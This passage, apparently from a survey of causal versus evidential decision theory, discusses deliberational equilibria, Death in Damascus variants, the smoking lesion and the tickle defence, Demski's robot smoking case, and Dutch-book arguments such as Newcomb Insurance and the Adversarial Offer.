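How much that 85% matters depends on how we interpret a mixed equilibrium. If the agent acts on its probabilities, it will usually take the envelope, but if it may pick any of the tied options, taking the envelope is merely allowed. Solomon leaves open whether aversion to risk in utility itself is rational, and argues that CDT has an answer either way. If it is rational, a causal theorist can build it into the theory, and if not, they can dismiss the intuition as a familiar mistake. Risk aversion explains well why people want to play safe when there is a safe option, but Solomon accepts that it can't explain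 everything. In Death in Damascus, both cities carry the same risk, and so does the unpredictable coin for a traveller at equilibrium, so risk aversion favours none of them.

### Choosing between equilibria

If a problem has several equilibria, deliberation determines which one the player reaches in Skyrms's model. In the nice demon's problem, the player's initial probability determines the result. This is reasonable if that probability rests on evidence, such as the player's habits, which the demon could have known, but less so if it is arbitrary. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) raises the related difficulty that the description of a decision problem can leave important features of the deliberation undetermined, and uses this point to answer Hare and Hedden's argument against CDT.

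Deliberation can also rule out some equilibria. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down, Bob chooses Left or Right, and each gets 1 if they choose Down and Left, and nothing otherwise. Up and Right is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could gain by changing their choice alone. But if they start by giving every act some probability, Down looks better to Ann and Left looks better to Bob, so they never end up at Up and Right.

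Arntzenius proposes instead that a perfectly rational agent is always in equilibrium, and in one worth at least as much as any other. Such an agent would never have the wrong probabilities, so it has no need to revise them. He regards the step-by-step process as only a "crutch" that helps us see that equilibria exist. For the player facing the nice demon, the equilibria are certainty of Act 1 (worth 1), certainty of Act 2 (worth 2), and the tie at s = 2/3 (worth 2/3), so Arntzenius's rule selects Act 2.

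Most people would want the agent to end up at the equilibrium with the highest utility, but this is hard to square with CDT. When an agent is certain of an act, the act's causal expected utility (U) equals its evidential expected value (V), so ranking such equilibria by U is the same as ranking them by V. A causal theorist who dismisses the million in Newcomb's problem as mere good news therefore needs a reason to let good news decide here. Arntzenius's idealisation provides a reason of sorts, since his agent was never at any other equilibrium and so never switches to get better news. That reason is less help to an ordinary player who is already 90% sure of choosing Act 1.

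The rule also works badly in games. If Ann and Bob each chose their favourite equilibrium in the first game, Ann would play Up and Bob would play Right, and both would get nothing. Arntzenius notices this and says the players can avoid it if they deliberate from common starting probabilities and know each other's rules for revising them. So in games he needs the process of deliberation that he treats as dispensable for a single agent.

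### When there is no equilibrium

In an earlier paper on ratifiability, Skyrms warned against assuming that a solution exists. A player who can randomise at no cost has a ratifiable option against a predictor who can't anticipate the result. But a mean demon might foresee that the player will randomise, or even foresee the outcome.

Schwarz develops this into a problem for his own view. Suppose Death can foresee how the traveller's indecision will turn out, and that survival is worth 0 and death −10. A traveller who is evenly undecided between Aleppo and Damascus is certain to die, so the indecision is worth −10. But he doesn't know where Death is, so deciding on either city would have a U of −5. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is a decision for either city. The problem gets worse if Death always foresees the result of indecision but foresees straightforward decisions only 60% of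 the time. Deciding on a city then gives the traveller a 40% chance of survival, compared with none if he stays undecided. Yet whichever city he decides on, he will think the other offers a 60% chance of survival.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow replies that the theory shouldn't treat indecision as an option. If it does, there is still an equilibrium, in which staying undecided has probability 0 and each city has probability 1/2. But an agent with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory both requires indecision and forbids it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but holds that any theory on which indecision can be the solution must take into account how bad it would be.

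Treating the end state of deliberation as mere belief doesn't obviously help. Schwarz imagines that Death's sister will strike the traveller down if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. Arntzenius excludes predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's final probabilities, arguing that the laws of nature are probably continuous and no physical system could work that way. That may exclude the sister as described. But if her probability of striking rose smoothly with the traveller's uncertainty, Arntzenius's theory would still have him end deliberation with 50% confidence that he will go to each city, which is the state in which she is most likely to strike.

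Schwarz considers several responses to such a case. Every choice may be irrational, decision theory may not apply, or it may be indeterminate which choices are permitted. There may also be a fallback rule that allows an unratifiable act. He is tempted to say that the traveller should just decide on a city, since the reason against each applies equally to the other.

If that is right, it may also be permissible to choose an unratifiable act when a ratifiable one exists. In Schwarz's last example, the traveller can also go to Homs, but would be tortured there. The god Dionysos has probably predicted the choice, even if it results from indecision. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in that city to make the traveller join a mildly unpleasant revel. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus.

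| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice. A traveller who is sure of going there expects to lose 20 and would expect to lose 25 anywhere else. It still seems crazy to choose torture over a dull evening. One could defend going to Homs as causal theorists defend taking both boxes, by saying that Dionysos foresaw a rational choice and the gas is already in place. Schwarz is undecided about that defence.

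Gallow thinks the answer depends on how much better each choice would seem than the alternatives once the traveller had made it. With the payoffs above, a traveller who chose Aleppo or Damascus would think that choice 9 better than going to Homs, while one who chose Homs would think it only 5 better than the alternatives. Gallow therefore recommends Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas cost 30 instead of 25, Homs would seem 10 better, and Gallow would recommend Homs.

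## What do causal and evidential agents do in the smoking cases?

Susan should smoke if she follows CDT and abstain if she follows EDT. EDT's advice depends on the probability of the lesion being 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. It isn't obvious how those probabilities could be true of people who follow EDT.

### Is the case consistent?

If everyone in Susan's town follows EDT and believes these figures, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so the lesion can't be more common among smokers. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking is again no sign of the lesion. Demski makes this objection in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), an online essay on whether the case supports CDT. He calls the problem "ill-posed" because the story assumes that the lesion makes people more likely to smoke, but evidential agents who believe the story aren't inclined to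 smoke.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) presents a formal model in which whether a person smokes depends on their decision theory, their beliefs about the population, the lesion, and other chance factors. If a person follows EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs alone determine whether they smoke. So the lesion can affect smoking only if it changes people's decision theory or beliefs, or if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

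Most smokers have never heard of decision theory, so that condition is easy to meet, and Susan could take her figures from ordinary smokers. But she would need a reason to think the figures apply to her. Other people's smoking is evidence of the lesion because the lesion causes them to smoke, whereas hers would result from a calculation. If the calculation comes out the same with or without the lesion, her smoking is no evidence of it. Her two conditional probabilities are then equal, V is higher by 10 for smoking, and she smokes. A whole town of evidential agents could reason this way without contradiction, since they would all smoke, and smoking would not be evidence of who had the lesion.

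Skyrms points out that a causal agent who is certain she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem assigns probability zero to taking one box. Her probability of getting the million given that she takes one box is then undefined, so V can't favour taking one box. Likewise, if Susan is certain that she will smoke, abstaining has no V to compare with the V of smoking.

The two theories disagree about smoking only if the lesion influences the choice in a way the agent can't detect beforehand. Defenders of EDT have argued that this never happens to a rational agent.

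### The tickle defence

The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to. In the version in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, for example, it causes them to enjoy smoking. If the lesion works through desire, Susan can check whether she wants to smoke.

Suppose half the town has the lesion, and 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of those without it crave cigarettes. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without it do. So 74% of smokers and 26% of abstainers have the lesion. Someone who knew only those last two figures would give smoking a V of −64 and abstaining a V of −26, and would abstain.

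But Susan notices that she has the craving. Among people with the craving, 80% have the lesion, and this holds for those who smoke and those who abstain alike. So for her:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80

The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence. The craving screens off her act from the lesion, so EDT now agrees with CDT that she should smoke. This argument is called the tickle defence, after a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. A player who has checked for the tickle learns nothing more about the box from their own choice.

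Not every influence on a choice comes with a craving or a tickle. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute, which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires (a "metatickle"). Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, works through his argument with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Let C be the proposition that the agent has the gene, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can affect what a rational agent does only by affecting its beliefs and desires. Given T, then, the gene makes no difference to whether the agent smokes:

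P(smoke | T and C) = P(smoke | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so smoking also makes no difference to the probability of the gene:

P(C | T and smoke) = P(C | T and abstain)

An agent who knows T therefore assigns each act a V equal to its U. Eells's argument requires that the agent be rational, know its own beliefs and desires, and believe that the gene influences its choice only through them.

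Richard Jeffrey's version does not rely on common causes. In a 1981 article he said that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, not the ones they started with. An agent who has thought the matter through knows what those are, so it learns almost nothing new by acting. For instance, a prisoner who has nearly decided whether to confess already knows almost as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

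### Where the defence breaks down

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, but he objected that decision theory should also be able to advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that one could say the same of any decision theory. CDT asks agents to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what, which may also be beyond them. Huttegger thinks one should compare two theories as guides by looking at the best version of each. That is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help a smoker who learns how badly she wanted a cigarette only when she lights one.

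Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a lesion that affects how people reason, not what they want. Everyone enjoys smoking, but people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule that tells them to smoke, such as CDT, and people without it tend to use one that tells them to abstain. Both groups think they are being rational. There is no craving for Susan to look for. This version also avoids the objection that the case is ill-posed, because the correlation can't disappear through everyone following the same theory.

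Eells ruled out such cases, arguing that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that this assumes everyone involved has already worked out which decision theory is correct. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people have been wrong about this for decades, whoever is right.

A defender of EDT could still say that knowing which rule you use is a kind of tickle. If Susan knows that she follows EDT, she already has good evidence that she lacks the lesion, and abstaining gives her no more. Neal's case therefore needs someone who finds out which rule they really follow only by choosing. Such people surely exist, since few of us could say in advance which rule we follow.

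Neal thinks such a person should smoke. Suppose you notice that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by doing something you consider irrational, and Neal wonders whether the idea is coherent.

A different kind of objection grants that the agent's act eventually becomes uninformative. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) imagines wanting popcorn at the cinema. He is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go and look. But he is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice, whenever there is some, and that he will go only if this influences him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, but it wouldn't cause there to be any.

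Since he thinks there is no popcorn, according to CDT he should stay in his seat. But going has a high V from the start, because if he goes there is probably popcorn. As he leans towards going, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. By the time he has nothing more to learn from his act, he is convinced that there is popcorn, and V and U are both higher for going. The screening off comes too late to prevent the mistake. Susan avoids this problem only because smoking is better for her with or without the lesion, so it doesn't matter if her probability for having it is distorted.

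### Can deliberation do the screening off?

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that deliberation leaves agents knowing what motivates them. Skyrms tested this in the 1980s with a model of an evidential deliberator, who keeps raising the probability of whichever act currently has the higher V. If deliberating doesn't change the probability of the lesion given each act, Susan drifts towards abstaining. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between those two probabilities closes as the agent becomes certain of either act, because Eells and Jeffrey held that the agent then knows what motivates it.

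With Susan's payoffs, smoking has the higher V when the gap, g, is below 0.1. Let s again be her probability of smoking, and suppose that g = 2.4 × s × (1 − s). Then g is 0.6 when s is 0.5, and zero when she is certain of either act.

If she starts at s = 0.5, abstaining looks better by 50 and s falls. At about s = 0.044, g has shrunk to 0.1 and the two acts are tied. If s went any lower, smoking would look better and s would rise. So she stays there, about 4% likely to smoke, while her act is still evidence about the lesion. She becomes certain of smoking only if she starts with s above 0.956.

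Skyrms found the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where he describes the deliberator as nearly sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The theories still disagree, because when two acts are tied, EDT permits either while CDT forbids one.

Eells responded by adding a sense of urgency to the model, so that an agent who wants to reach a decision avoids getting stuck between acts. Huttegger objects that impatience isn't part of how the agent values the outcomes, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should push the agent towards taking two boxes rather than one.

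Huttegger instead has the gap keep closing for as long as the agent deliberates, because an agent whose acts are tied can still learn more about its own inclinations. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends on s, so it stops closing when s stops changing. Suppose Susan's gap starts at 0.6 and shrinks by a fifth in each round. After eight rounds it is still just above 0.1, and she has been leaning further towards abstaining. After nine it is 0.08, and smoking looks better. From then on she moves towards smoking until she is certain she will smoke.

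Huttegger assumes that the agent always moves towards the act with the higher V, that the two conditional probabilities always move towards each other and never separate again, that both changes are continuous, and that nothing else affects deliberation. Under those conditions, an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem ends up certain of taking both boxes, wherever in the interior of the model it starts and whatever the exact speeds of the changes. The gap between the conditional probabilities only has to become small enough for taking both boxes to have the higher V, and doesn't have to close completely.

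The weak point is the assumption that the gap keeps closing. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent could ever learn by introspection. He says such an agent doesn't see itself as acting with "integrity", meaning that it doesn't think its choice rests purely on its beliefs, desires and the decision rule it accepts. A causal agent can be in the same uncomfortable position, but CDT lets it disregard the correlation it can't explain. Huttegger therefore answers Skyrms only for agents whose introspection is good enough, which leaves Lewis's doubt about other agents unanswered.

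The reconciliation is also less robust for self-frustrating choices. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. The traveller, Tereza, starts with a probability of 0.99 that Death is in Aleppo if she flees and 0.01 if she stays. If these two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 and fleeing is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so she becomes certain that she will stay. By contrast, a causal agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up slightly less than 50% confident that she will flee, and values the two acts equally.

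If Tereza's two probabilities became equal at a value below 0.45 instead, fleeing would look better at that point. What an evidential agent does in this problem therefore depends on how its probabilities change, and it will match the causal agent only if they change in one particular way. This doesn't matter for Susan, because once her two probabilities are equal, smoking is better by 10 whatever their common value.

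### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski's essay then constructs a smoking case that is consistent and has no tickle. A factory has built two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1, because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they don't have the list.

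Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that calculates the value of each act from those beliefs and the robot's preferences. The belief module has no information about the preferences and can't observe the calculation. So a smoke-lover chooses according to its preferences without knowing that it is a smoke-lover. Demski admits this is a bad way to build an agent, but thinks people are sometimes ignorant of their own values in a similar way.

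| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The smoke-lover's payoffs are the same as Susan's. Under CDT, smoking is better by 10 for a smoke-lover and worse by 1 for any other robot, no matter how likely the robot thinks the hunter is to come. So causal smoke-lovers smoke and other causal robots don't.

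Suppose each evidential robot occasionally experiments, so that even robots with no reason to smoke do so at a small rate e. This gives every robot some smokers to draw conclusions from. The smoke-lovers can't all abstain except when experimenting, because smoking would then be equally common in both types and would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. Each smoke-lover would calculate that smoking was better by 10, and would smoke. But they can't all smoke either, because nearly every smoker would then be a smoke-lover and nearly every abstainer would not. That would make V about −90 for smoking and about 0 for abstaining, so they would abstain.

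The smoke-lovers must therefore smoke at some rate r that makes the two acts equally good. (Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could keep them at this rate.) With equal numbers of each type, the share of smokers whom the hunter destroys is r ÷ (r + e). If r and e are both small, nearly all robots abstain, so the hunter destroys about half of the abstainers. For a smoke-lover:

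V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × r ÷ (r + e)

V(abstain) = −50

These are equal when r ÷ (r + e) = 0.6, which gives r = 1.5e. For example, if e is 1% and there are 1,000 robots of each type, then 15 smoke-lovers and 10 other robots smoke. The hunter destroys 60% of the smokers and about 50% of the abstainers, and the extra 10 percentage points of risk cancel out the pleasure of smoking.

A reader worked out the general case in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers among all robots, and k the number of times more often they smoke than the others, so that r = ke. The hunter now destroys a share kn ÷ (kn + 1 − n) of smokers and about n of abstainers. For a tie, the share among smokers must again be higher by 0.1:

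kn ÷ (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives:

k = 1 + 1 ÷ (9n − 10n²)

This works only when n is below 0.9. Above that, the hunter already destroys more than 90% of all robots, so the share among smokers can't be 0.1 higher. Smoke-lovers must instead smoke often enough to lower the share among abstainers. Call their smoking rate p. As e is tiny, nearly all smokers are now smoke-lovers, so V(smoke) is about −90. Of the abstainers, a share n(1 − p) ÷ (1 − np) are smoke-lovers. The two acts are tied when that share is 0.9, which gives:

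p = 10 − 9 ÷ n

| Share of smoke-lovers (n) | How often evidential smoke-lovers smoke |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25e |
| 0.5 | 1.5e |
| 0.8 | 2.25e |
| 0.95 | 53% of the time |
| 1 | Always |

The reader confirmed both formulas with a computer simulation. In the last row, every robot knows that it is a smoke-lover, so smoking gives it no new evidence and EDT agrees with CDT.

In most of these populations, evidential smoke-lovers almost never smoke, but the hunter destroys them anyway. Defenders of EDT can point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, but they can't say the same here, since a causal smoke-lover gets −90 and an evidential one gets about −100. Sjölander proposes judging a decision theory by how well people would do on average if a policymaker got everyone to follow it. With equal numbers of each type, and ignoring experiments, causal robots average −45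 and evidential robots −50. For the original smoking lesion, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct and their decision theory affects their welfare only through their actions.

Another reader argues that the robots' calculation is at fault, not EDT. A smoke-lover considers that it might not be one, but still evaluates that case with a smoke-lover's preferences. If it doesn't know its preferences, it should evaluate each case with the preferences it would have in that case. Both types would then do the same calculation and act alike, so smoking would not be evidence of type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking would be better by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and every robot would smoke under either theory.

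This seems right as a criticism of the robots' design. But it doesn't remove the problem for an agent already built this way, and a person may be such an agent if tastes she is unaware of influence her choices.

### The mirrored case

The same reader changed the payoffs to produce a case that seems to count against CDT. These robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking but then becomes ill and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter is coming and −90 if he isn't. Other robots value smoking at −100 either way, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

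The hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers and nobody else, so a smoke-lover would do well to smoke. If its probability for being a smoke-lover is 0.5, then:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

A causal smoke-lover therefore abstains and gets 0. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that no other robot would ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover:

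V(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

It smokes, the hunter destroys it before it can fall ill, and it gets 10.

A third reader replied that CDT is right here, and retold the case to make this more intuitive. A kingdom contains good and evil people who don't know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which a good person values at 10, and gives an evil person lifelong itching, which has a value of −100. To a good person the sword is worth 10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil. The reader says that picking up the sword would be foolish if most people in the kingdom are evil.

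Someone who feels a warm glow at the thought of heroic deeds might conclude that they must be a good person. That glow is a "tickle", a feeling from which they can learn about themselves before they choose, and the robots have nothing like it. The reader thinks that people who could learn about themselves only from their own choices should leave the sword alone.

This strong intuition may come from imagining someone who picks up the sword without thinking about what this reveals. If evil people never pick it up, because they gain nothing from heroic deeds and risk the itching, then anyone who finds themselves reaching for it has excellent evidence that they are good. A CDT agent can use that evidence too if it notices which way it is leaning. In the mirrored case, smoking has the higher U for a smoke-lover who assigns a probability above 0.9 to being one. If only smoke-lovers tend to smoke,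 a smoke-lover sure it would smoke would assign a probability well above 0.9, and one sure it would abstain would assign 0.5 or below. Both acts are then ratifiable, and the choice is self-reinforcing, like the one the nice demon offers. Causal smoke-lovers get 0 because they begin without any expectation of smoking and their belief module can't observe a change of mind.

Demski called the mirrored case an excellent example and tried to find a rule that handled both cases. For each act, the agent would update on having chosen it, then hold the probabilities fixed and calculate the margin by which it beat the alternative. The agent would choose the act with the larger margin. In the original robot case, the margin for a smoke-lover is 10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so it smokes. In the mirrored case, the margin for smoking is again 10. But a robot that abstains has a probability of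 at most 0.5 of being a smoke-lover, so it expects smoking would have been worth −40 or less. The margin for abstaining is therefore at least 40, and the rule gives the same advice as CDT. Demski conceded that the rule didn't work as intended.

### When an agent knows its own mixed strategy

The robots' trouble comes from not knowing what causes their choices. Demski also argues that an agent with enough self-knowledge would choose the same act under CDT and EDT. The choices can differ only when the act is evidence about its own causes, and an agent that already knows all the direct causes of its act gets no such evidence from it.

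Demski shows that exactly the same mixed strategies are acceptable under CDT and EDT if certain conditions hold. The agent needs to know only its own mixed strategy (how likely it is to perform each act), and it must know this when it compares its options. It must give every act at least some small probability e, so that V is always defined, and give any further probability only to acts that its theory ranks highest. The mixed strategy must also be the only direct cause of the act, so that, given the strategy, only chance determines which act the agent performs.

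Suppose Susan knows that she will smoke with probability 0.3. The lesion may be part of the reason why the probability is 0.3 rather than 0.1, but she has already taken that into account. If chance now leads her to smoke, she learns nothing more about the lesion, so smoking is better by 10 under both theories. Neither theory therefore allows her to smoke with probability only 0.3. The only acceptable strategy is to smoke with probability 1 − e, the highest the rules permit. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem will take both boxes as often as it can if the predictor can foresee only its mixed strategy.

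Demski's robots don't meet these conditions because they don't know their own strategies. An evidential smoke-lover that knew it smoked at a rate of 1.5e, while other robots smoked at a rate of e, would know that it was a smoke-lover. It would then expect the hunter to come whether or not it smoked, so it would smoke.

The argument also fails if the predictor can foresee how the randomisation will turn out. Suppose an agent knows that it will take both boxes with probability 0.99 and one box with probability 0.01, and that the predictor has foreseen which of these will happen. If the agent takes one box, the million is certainly there, so V is $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. U is still $1,000 higher for taking both. Knowing its strategy doesn't help the agent here, because its act carries further information about the prediction.

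In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is imperfect, provided the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one box than given both. A predictor that was even slightly successful at guessing the result of the randomisation would meet this condition.

Jeffrey's attempt to use ratifiability to make EDT agree with CDT met a similar problem. He had hoped that once a prisoner knew his own decision, carrying it out would tell him nothing about the other prisoner. According to Sobel, Jeffrey had changed his mind by 1983 because of a case Bas van Fraassen suggested. Whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess might also stop the other, so a failure to carry out the decision would be evidence about what the other prisoner does. Sobel finds the case possible but far-fetched, since a stroke, for example, is unlikely to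 stop both prisoners at once.

A lesion could more plausibly affect Susan in this way, by sometimes making her reach for a cigarette after she had decided to abstain. Her smoking would then be evidence of the lesion even though she knew what she had decided. But smoking against her decision would no longer be something she did at will, so it isn't clear that either theory should treat it as a choice.

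## Can a causal agent lose money across a sequence of choices?

Ahmed argues that a causal agent is certain to lose money in some sequences of choices, because it ignores what an act is evidence of when choosing the act but takes that evidence into account afterwards. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if an agent would accept them one at a time but would lose money overall whatever happens. Many philosophers regard an agent who would accept a Dutch book as irrational.

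### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance has two stages. The agent first faces a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Then, before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows all this from the start and is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen its choice of boxes.

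| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, the bottom plan pays $50 more than the top one, and the second pays $50 more than the third. So both plans that include betting "right" are dominated.

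A sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices before making the present one, starts with the bet. Betting "right" is better if the prediction has more than a 75% chance of being right, so the agent will bet "right" whatever it does first. If x is its probability that the predictor expected one box, then:

U(one box) = 125x − 75(1 − x) = 200x − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

Taking one box is better when x is above 0.5. The agent therefore ends up with the top plan or the third, and either way it knows of another plan that would have paid $50 more.

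In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds three equilibria at the first stage:

- The agent decides to take one box. It expects $125, and thinks that taking both would have brought $25.
- The agent decides to take both. It expects $25, and thinks that taking one would have cost it $75.
- The agent stays evenly undecided, which is worth $75. If the predictor can foresee how the indecision will end, the agent bets "right" and gets $125 or $25. If the predictor can only guess, the agent bets "wrong", and the four possible results again average $75.

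Schwarz favours best-equilibrium CDT, which permits only the best equilibrium, so on his view the agent should take one box and bet "right".

Ahmed uses the case to challenge the main argument for taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of acts. Since causal agents violate the principle for sequences, he concludes that they have no good reason to insist on the one for single acts.

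### A sure loss of fifty cents

An agent who takes one box and bets "right" in Newcomb Insurance probably ends up $125 richer. In Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases, the agent can lose money for certain. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected the agent to press it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent can then take a bet that pays $0.50 if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. The agent will take the bet because it trusts the predictor.

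Pressing the button therefore loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. Not pressing gains $0.50 if the predictor expected the agent not to press, and loses $1.50 otherwise. So pressing has the higher U whenever the agent is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected it to press. The agent could have kept its money by neither pressing nor betting.

Schwarz replies that the agent shouldn't stick with the beliefs it starts with. The first choice is self-reinforcing, and the better equilibrium is not pressing, which is worth $0.50. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore avoids the loss. A more permissive CDT, which allows any equilibrium, seems to let the agent settle on pressing, but Schwarz isn't sure that pressing is an equilibrium. If an agent who was sure it would press had not pressed, it might have concluded that the predictor was wrong and declined the bet. That would have left it with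 $0, which is better than losing $0.50.

### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a case in which the agent's starting beliefs don't matter. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Any box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, and EDT recommends buying neither.

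CDT recommends buying one of the boxes. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the predictor predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. These probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he knows he follows CDT, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

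An agent who follows EDT would make the same choice on Monday, since anyone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay $0.20 to prevent it. The argument assumes the buyer can predict that he will buy a box, but he doesn't need to know which one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller doesn't need to know what is in the boxes, since someone else could predict the buyer's choice and fill them. This is their reply to a possible objection, that a bookmaker who knows more than the customer can always make money, so the customer's losses prove nothing about the customer.

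The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate, either. If it is right 55% of the time, the seller can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. One box will still have a U of at least $0.05, but the buyer will lose about $0.055 on average. Most people are probably predictable enough for the seller to profit this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

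### Paying to swap boxes

Gallow describes a case with three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has forecast which one the agent will end up with and filled them as follows.

| Predictor expected | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The prediction is right 80% of the time, and the two possible errors are equally likely. After the agent picks a box, an assistant offers, for $60, to swap it for the next one (A to B, B to C or C to A).

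Suppose the agent picked A. Whether it keeps A or swaps, there is a 10% chance that the predictor expected C, in which case B is worth $200 less than A. Otherwise B is worth $100 more. The expected gain from swapping is therefore 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, or $10 after the fee. The same calculation applies to the other boxes, so a causal agent always pays to swap.

The causal agent ends up with a box worth $0 on average, so it loses $60 on average. It could have picked that box for free at the start. If the predictor were never wrong, the agent would be certain to lose $60. An evidential agent keeps its first box because V is $0 for keeping it and −$60 for swapping.

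This argument assumes less about self-prediction than the others, because swapping is better by $10 no matter how confident the agent is that it will swap. Gallow therefore needs only what he calls Minimal CDT, the rule that you should choose one act over another if it would look better no matter which of the two you were sure of choosing. He accepts this rule but rejects orthodox CDT.

In a second version, the agent's predictions of its later choices do matter. The agent can pay $60 to have the boxes offered in a different order. If it doesn't pay, it can take A or go on to choose between B and C. If it pays, it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. It predicts that it will take A if it doesn't pay and B if it does, so it pays $60 to get B instead of A.

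### Buying a bet and selling it back

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* adds two bets to Death in Damascus. The traveller thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, and Death's forecast is practically certain to be right. When choosing a city, the traveller can also buy a ticket for 1 that pays 3 if he survives. At that moment he gives himself an even chance of surviving, so the ticket's U is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and he buys it.

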